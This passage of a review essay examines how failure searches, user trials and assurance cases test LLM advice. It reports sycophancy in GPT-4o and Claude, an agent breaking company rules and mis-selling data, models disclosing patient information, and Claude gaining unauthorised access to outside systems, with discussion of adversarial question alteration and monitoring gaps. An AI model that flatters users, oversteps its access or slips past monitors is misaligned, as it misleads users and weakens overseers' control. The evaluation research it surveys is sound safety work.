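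| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues prefer it | Unchanged | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes one number impossible and adds an option for reporting this | The added option | High |

Each alteration works as a metamorphic relation, so it can raise a false alarm if it does not change the question as the tester intended. Two physicians checked 100 questions for each of three kinds of alteration, and judged 97% of the impossible values, 96% of the inversions and 86% of the expanded choices valid. Pan and colleagues regard negation and distraction as almost always valid because of how the agent constructs them.

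Invalid questions add up over repeated attempts, as a judge's false alarms do. If 5% of alterations were invalid and each counted as a failure, five rounds would produce failures on 23% of the questions, even for a model that answered every valid one correctly. The agent checks its altered questions for medical consistency, and the physicians assessed a sample of them, but invalid questions are probably more common among those that made a model fail.

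### What the 94% measures

The search counts a question as failed if any one of up to five attempts to make the model fail succeeds, so combining the two medians doesn't show that a typical model really knows the answer to about 5% of exam questions. If the rounds were independent and equally difficult, a 43% chance of failure in each would be enough to produce the result, since 1 − 0.57⁵ is about 0.94. A 21% chance per round would produce o4-mini's 69%.

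The rounds were not actually independent. The agent avoided combinations it had already tried without success, and in the last two rounds it applied several alterations to one question. The questions that reached those rounds were also probably the ones the model answered most reliably. The 43% therefore only illustrates how much five attempts can inflate a failure rate, and it is a poor fit for some models. Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3 often failed at the first attempt, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after the agent had changed tactics and combined alterations.

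Strict marking also contributed to the failures. Question inversion caused the most failures of any single alteration, with an average failure rate of 60%. To pass, a model has to select every option except the original answer, and a partly correct selection counts as wrong. A model that judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would select the right set 59% of the time. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 picked three of the four right options and failed. This is a lapse in logic, but it is weak evidence that the model would give a patient bad advice.

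### Altered messages from patients

Patients don't ask multiple-choice questions, so Pan and colleagues also used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, with rubrics written by physicians, to test the six models that did best on them. The agent picked a criterion that a model's first reply had met and rewrote the user's message once, using distraction, bait or an impossible number. On average, 76% of the new replies violated the chosen criterion. Physicians judged 92% to 97% of the altered messages to be valid, depending on the kind of alteration. GPT-4.1, which served as the judge, agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 verdicts.

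The agent had only one attempt, so the worst-of-five calculation does not apply here. The researchers also rate all three alterations as medium or high in plausibility, so the 76% is a better guide than the 94% to what could happen to a patient. But the agent chose which criterion to attack and wrote a message designed to make the model break it. A real patient might write a similar sentence without that aim. To interpret the 76%, a tester would also need to know how often a model drops the same criterion after a harmless rewording.

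Some of the printed failures are beyond dispute. In one, a user asks for help editing a note about a man with heart disease, in which the agent has changed the dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, from 25 milligrams to 5 grams. GPT-4o changed this to 5 milligrams without saying so and assured the user that the man's drugs had no known significant interactions at these doses. Even a partial oracle would reject this reply, because it should have questioned the 5-gram dose.

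Other failures are debatable. In one case, a user in northern Norway asked whether it was all right to take 40 micrograms of vitamin D a day. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied to the original message that this was likely to be safe, but that the user should see a doctor before starting. In the altered message, the user added that a colleague's aunt, who has the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, became seriously ill while taking such supplements. The model again called the dose generally safe for most adults, but warned more firmly against starting it without medical advice. The judge recorded a failure because the reply no longer presented the dose as adequate, though some doctors might prefer the second reply.

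In another case, a user says their endocrinologist advised splitting a daily dose of insulin glargine in two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agrees that this makes sense. Under the rubric, any approval of splitting this insulin counts as a failure. Physicians could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should contradict a patient's specialist.

The search was also poor at ranking models. OpenAI's o3 had the highest ordinary HealthBench score, 42%, but under attack the differences among the six models were no larger than chance would produce. When nearly every system fails, a search does little to distinguish safer systems from less safe ones. The two benchmarks also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o was among the best on MedQA but dropped considerably on HealthBench.

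In one part of the audit, Pan and colleagues tested the models without attacking them. They wrote 81 requests for messages that would improperly disclose a patient's information, such as a doctor's email telling a church deacon a baby's diagnosis. The models produced the disclosure in 86% of cases, and in 67% when explicitly instructed to obey privacy law. The researchers designed the requests as traps, so these figures don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use either, but a busy doctor could send any of the requests without intending harm.

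### Members of the public using the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested what happens when people use LLMs to make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

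The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined themselves in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also put the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

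| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73% | – |
| Participants' final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients' final answers | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The participants who used models did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

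Much of the loss occurred in the exchange between person and model. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant supplied more in seven of those. In at least a third of all cases, the model named a relevant condition but the participant did not include one in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

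Two participants using GPT-4o had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A grader who saw only the second conversation might find the advice unremarkable. Bean and colleagues knew it was dangerous because they knew the participant had left out the sudden onset.

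A failure search that only grades replies to complete descriptions would miss this problem. The tester would have to include messages that leave out a crucial fact, and a rubric that requires the model to ask for it. A user asking the job question might not mention that they have no savings because they don't realise how much it matters. A reply that recommends resigning would be consistent with everything the user wrote, but a good adviser would have asked about money first.

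Bean and colleagues also selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that a model's score on them was largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users were right less than 20% of the time.

The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants. Automated failure searches usually have a language model write the user's messages, and a simulated patient that describes its symptoms clearly will seldom produce conversations like those that went wrong in the trial.

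The participants were not really ill, and people in pain may behave differently. The models are also from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that came after benchmarking, expert testing and a trial with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

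Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

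OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experienced people who were uneasy about the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

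The model probably gave flattering replies in the user trial, but the trial measured quality by whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects this weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. If so, users' liking for flattery helped cause the failure and also helped hide it in the trial.

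User ratings are less reliable when users enjoy a bad answer than when they ignore it. Suppose people give a thumbs-down to 5% of acceptable replies but only 3% of flattering ones. If the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate of thumbs-down falls from 4.8% to 4.4%. Anyone relying on that rate would wrongly conclude that the replies had improved, and ratings from more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Only the expert testers noticed a problem, though their complaint was vague and they had no statistics to support it.

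OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In an earlier statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

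### Flattery and distortion in real conversations

Developers have since published figures from ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of these concerned careers. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the 38,000, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, agreeing that someone should quit tomorrow without a plan, is close to the job question.

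Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back against its view, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Pan and colleagues' cognitive bait applies similar pressure by giving the model someone's opinion in favour of the wrong answer. Search and real use both point to the same weakness, although at very different rates.

Anthropic also combined the two methods. Users had shared conversations through the feedback button in which earlier models were sycophantic, and Anthropic had newer models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies. The test is deliberately hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This is good evidence of improvement on failures Anthropic knew about. But the conversations came only from people who used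 the feedback button, so the test does not measure the reliability of the advice other users receive. Anthropic adds that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training designed to reduce sycophancy.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had language models rate how severely each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe rating was for distorting beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

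By the rule of three, a tester would need a random sample of about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a severe potential to distort beliefs. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Users' ratings were again misleading, because rated conversations with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret.

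### Harm that builds up

Distortion of beliefs usually grew during a conversation. Typically, the user suggested something, the model confirmed it, and the user built a larger claim on the confirmation. A tester who scored each reply separately might see a series of slightly overenthusiastic answers. The other two problems mostly stayed at the same level throughout a conversation, as people kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

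Some effects appear only over weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). A single conversation had no such effect. In the same research, an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users made them feel better in the moment, but the benefit faded and their emotional and social health did not improve.

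An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is tiny for any one person, and a single comparison of two groups would need about 4,400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is also a difference between topics, so it does not show that the AI gave bad advice. But no reviewer could find this kind of harm in a transcript, however good the rubric, because every reply might be acceptable. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. It also cites evidence from Luettgau and colleagues that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

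### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The failure rates above range from 94% to 0.076%, but they measure different things. Pan and colleagues' 94% is the share of exam questions on which an agent could eventually make a model fail. Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is the share of all conversations, many of them about software, with one type of severe problem. A patient who reads that 94% of answers collapse will be too alarmed, while one who reads that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 has a severe problem may overlook the higher rate for personal questions.

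All three kinds of evidence indicate that a high exam score is a poor reason to trust a system's advice. The search and the Oxford trial also found that small differences in a message can change the advice a person receives. A tester could draw on both for the job question by omitting any mention of the user's savings from some messages and, in others, adding a sister who insists that resigning is the only decent choice.

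The sharpest conflict is over whether users can judge advice. OpenAI's trial relied on their approval, but participants in the Oxford trial could barely tell the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. Someone who asks an assistant about employment law usually does so because they don't know the law. If it invents a right to six months' paid leave, they will probably be satisfied with the answer. They may discover the mistake when their employer refuses the leave, but the conversation is over by then, and its record shows only that they were satisfied. Sharma and colleagues consider their own estimates of actual harm a likely lower bound because people may never return to report a regret, or may not realise that anything went wrong.

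An expert or a judge reading the records would catch some of these errors but, as with the sudden headache, a record contains only what the user chose to write. Sharma and colleagues found that fabricated information distorted beliefs much less often than excessive agreement did. This may be partly because a judge can see agreement in the conversation itself but needs outside facts to recognise a fabrication.

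Anthropic proposes to follow up with people who received guidance and ask what they did. If someone had asked about leaving work, an interviewer could learn within a few months whether the promised leave existed and what the person had not told the assistant.

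## Assurance arguments built on failure search

An assistant may promise someone leave that does not exist, and follow-up interviews may reveal the mistake only months later. The developer has to decide whether to release the assistant before then. An assurance case sets out the grounds for that decision. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

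A developer might claim that the assistant seldom misstates employment law to users in one country, and offer as evidence 3,000 replies in which a lawyer found no misstatement. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim depends on the usual assumptions behind a clean result, and on nobody having changed the assistant since. Developers can easily leave this argument out, because "we found none, so there are few" seems to need no defence.

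### Confidence as the removal of doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* proposes writing such assumptions down as doubts, called defeaters, and measuring confidence by how many have been removed. It illustrates three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim (Tweety is a penguin). An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence (Tweety is a bat). An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may not follow even if the evidence is true (Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young).

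Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim that its markings are unambiguous is supported by a design review that found no ambiguities and a log of trials that shows no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence. The reviewers may have examined an old design or followed a poor procedure. The log may be inaccurate, the trials may have been too few, and the users or the conditions of use may have been unusual. The developers remove the first four doubts but not the last two, so confidence in the claim is "four out of six", written 4|6.

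The log of trials shows no failures, and both remaining doubts are about whether the test resembled real use. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a passed test is meaningful only when someone identifies the doubt it removes.

The notation 4|6 means that four of six identified doubts have been removed. It is not a fraction or a probability. Suppose reviewers of the assistant list 12 doubts and remove 10, and an outsider then adds the doubt that the assistant may tell people what they want to hear. Confidence goes from 10|12 to 10|13, although the assistant hasn't changed. The count also treats trivial and grave doubts alike. Goodenough and colleagues therefore care less about the total than about which doubts remain and whether they deserve more work.

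Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method keeps a positive argument for the claim and attaches doubts to it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain that this is needed because people have to judge whether the evidence and reasoning are good enough, and people are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Each doubt can grow into a smaller argument that confirms or refutes it, and the record stays available to later assessors. Before stopping, assessors should have considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their decision.

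### A small case for the job question

The claim "The assistant gives good advice about leaving work to care for a parent" is too vague for either method, because reviewers who disagree about what counts as good advice will also disagree about what would refute the claim. A developer can replace it with narrower claims. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Bounded claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
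|---|---|---|
| It invents a leave entitlement in fewer than one reply in 1,000 | No inventions reported in 4,000 randomly chosen replies to real users | Graders may miss subtler inventions |
| It does not tell users who say they have no savings to resign at once without mentioning income | A search that finds this fault in 90% of assistants altered to have it, and finds nothing here | The natural fault may be harder to trigger |
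| It gives no telephone number outside an approved list | A filter that checks every reply | The list may be out of date |
| It recommends resigning about equally often whatever the user's name, within ten percentage points | A gap of three points between two names, with 400 replies for each | Other names may produce larger gaps |

For the first claim, suppose the developer mixed 60 planted inventions into the replies and the graders caught them all. At 95% confidence, the graders catch at least 95% of inventions. With that sensitivity, the 4,000 clean replies imply a rate of inventions below about 0.08%. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

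The second claim depends on an adaptive search, which can refute it with one counterexample. If the search raises no false alarms, a clean result cuts the odds that the fault exists tenfold, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter the fault if it did exist. The third claim hardly needs a search, because the filter enforces it. Testers would only have to check that no reply bypasses the filter.

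All four claims could be true even if the assistant is a bad adviser. It might agree with every plan that users propose, or wear down a hesitant person over a long conversation. Goodenough and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own example, because the list of keypad errors may be incomplete even if the developers have dealt with every error on it. OpenAI had this gap in 2025, when it approved the GPT-4o update using evaluations that did not measure sycophancy. Adding a fifth claim about agreeing with users would help with that failure, but the list of five could still be incomplete.

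### Twenty rules and 456 customer-service runs

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a list of checks can leave open even when a company has written down what it wants. Huang used 456 recorded runs from a benchmark in which an AI agent helps simulated customers of a telephone company. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure counts are a poor guide to current systems. Huang extracted 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting instructions, had people audit them, and then applied four methods in turn.

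| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | A broken rule anywhere in the run | 391 |
| Support check | A top-up or a claim of success that the agent's own information does not support | 401 |
| Warning monitor | A resemblance to runs that the benchmark failed | 407 |

The rule checker flagged 160 runs that the benchmark had passed. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a line after seeing that the line's contract has ended. The agent saw a record of an ended contract in 32 runs and restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

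Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. The agent followed this rule in all 181 runs where it applied. In one run, it read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them a two-dollar top-up. An assistant could likewise mention a user's lack of savings, as a rubric requires, and still recommend resigning at once.

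In the other 49 runs, no method found a failure. Huang does not count these runs as compliant, because each method looks only for its own kind of failure. The number of unflagged runs also depends on what counts as a failure. One of the 20 rules forbids the agent to write text and use a tool in the same message, and the agent broke it in 452 runs. Huang left this formatting rule out of the totals. Including it would have left at most four runs unflagged. The monitor's last six flags are on runs that the benchmark passed. The monitor's task was to predict benchmark failures, so those six are false alarms by that standard, and without them 55 runs would be unflagged.

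These runs are the first part of what Huang calls the residual. Only an independent audit or a check for some new kind of failure can reduce it.

The residual also includes requirements that Huang could write down but not establish. In 456 runs, the agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message, but those runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Counting each task as one independent trial gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate, compared with 0.66% if every run is counted. The 2.6% bound covers only that rule on tasks like these. No method could check whether a contract had really ended, because the agent and the checkers saw only the company's records.

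Stronger evidence can shrink this part. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, a program that inspects each action before it takes effect, and the gate rejected all of them. A system with the gate would never restore a line after seeing an ended contract, provided every action passes through the gate and the gate keeps the earlier records. The guarantee does not cover the system without the gate, and a gate cannot make an agent take a step it has skipped, such as running a diagnostic after a repair.

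The remaining part is the requirements nobody has discovered. In Huang's example, someone misleads an agent by giving it only selected true facts. Every fact passes inspection, and the agent breaks no rule because no rule covers the omitted facts. Researchers can search for missing requirements, for instance by studying how an agent's skills interact, but Huang concludes that "nothing certifies that none remain undiscovered".

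### Outside reviewers and Anthropic's risk report

The same doubts arise in a developer's case about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. One supporting claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that would affect their behaviour everywhere. The report defends this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", responds to the concern that the list of dangers is incomplete. One limitation the report states is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

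METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

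The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion without resolving a major doubt about whether the evidence supports it. If Anthropic's methods would have led it to report low risk even when risk was high, the report is weak evidence, and the conclusion has to rest on the models' limited capabilities. That support will weaken as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing.

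For another part of the risk report, METR had much more access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, and adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a failure. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An AI agent had helped select the transcripts, and it overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the overlooked set. The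 original scan might well have recognised this incident if it had included those transcripts.

Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Those four incidents serve as a small positive control. If they were a random sample, finding all four would show, at 95% confidence, only that the scan detects at least 47% of such incidents. They were also alike, since all four came from tests built by one outside partner. An incident without the signs that the first stage looked for would have been among the 98% of transcripts that Claude never reviewed.

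### Three positions on what search contributes

Some critics accept that search helps developers repair systems but deny that it can assure anyone about the failures that remain. In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Sceptics argue that developers decide where to search, repair what they find, and then report a clean result from a system they have adjusted to pass that search. Measuring detection with planted failures does not make the clean result trustworthy, because natural failures may be harder to find. Even among planted failures, AuditBench's detection rates for the same behaviours varied widely depending on how researchers had planted them.

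Sceptics dispute the premise that a detection rate measured on planted failures also holds for natural ones. The premise is more plausible for recognising failures than for finding the situations that trigger them. A false sentence about paid leave looks much the same to a lawyer whether a tester planted it or the assistant produced it unprompted, but the situation that makes an assistant produce it may be very different in the two cases. A random sample of real conversations avoids much of this difficulty because no searcher has to guess the situation. The sceptics' objection is therefore much stronger against adaptive searches for hidden faults than against the claim about leave entitlements in the small case.

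Kaur's calculations support the opposing view, that a search can assure a bounded claim if testers have measured its detection rate and false alarms. Defenders of this view can accept that the list of claims is incomplete, since a new kind of failure does not make the old claims false. Huang shows that they can also combine claims by adding the upper bounds on different failures and adding the chances that those bounds are wrong, even when the failures are related. Five failures, each with an upper bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence, give a combined bound of 0.5% at no less than 75% confidence. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester needs 99% confidence in each claim, which takes about 4,600 clean trials instead of 3,000.

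However, a bound on one kind of failure does not apply to another. For instance, an assistant that draws few user complaints may still misstate the law often. To bound the rate of misstatements, the developer would also have to measure them in the replies that nobody complained about.

People who treat search as one part of an assurance argument among several doubt that bounded claims cover the harms that matter most. They want monitoring, human review and limits on use to protect users from failures that nobody has listed. METR (2026) reasoned partly in this way in an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review relied in part on weeks of public use without a major incident.

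Limits on use can also make failures easier to recognise. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice outside a product's declared purpose as a failure even when the advice is correct. If a developer restricts an assistant to explaining leave entitlements and naming human advisers, reviewers can count any recommendation to resign as a failure without having to agree on whether it was wise. But the person with the sick mother then no longer gets help with the decision they asked about.

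This view rests on the disputable assumption that the other safeguards catch what the search misses. Huang's monitor, which had learned from benchmark results, caught 161 of the benchmark's 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Monitoring by user ratings could similarly miss bad advice that users like. Human reviewers see only what the user wrote. A developer who relies on these safeguards would therefore have to test them with planted failures too, and count how many they catch.

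### What regulators and companies require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it sets no detection rate that the testing must reach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that providers can show compliance with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk. According to Zhou, guidance on health software from the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization describes what developers must demonstrate but not how they should test products that contain language models.

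This leaves much to the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which would include open-ended red-teaming. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and without such a limit nobody can calculate how sensitive a search has to be. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it has promised in its framework.

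California's law SB-53 makes the frameworks partly enforceable. Large developers must publish one, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that never promised to measure its detection rate would not violate its framework by failing to do so.
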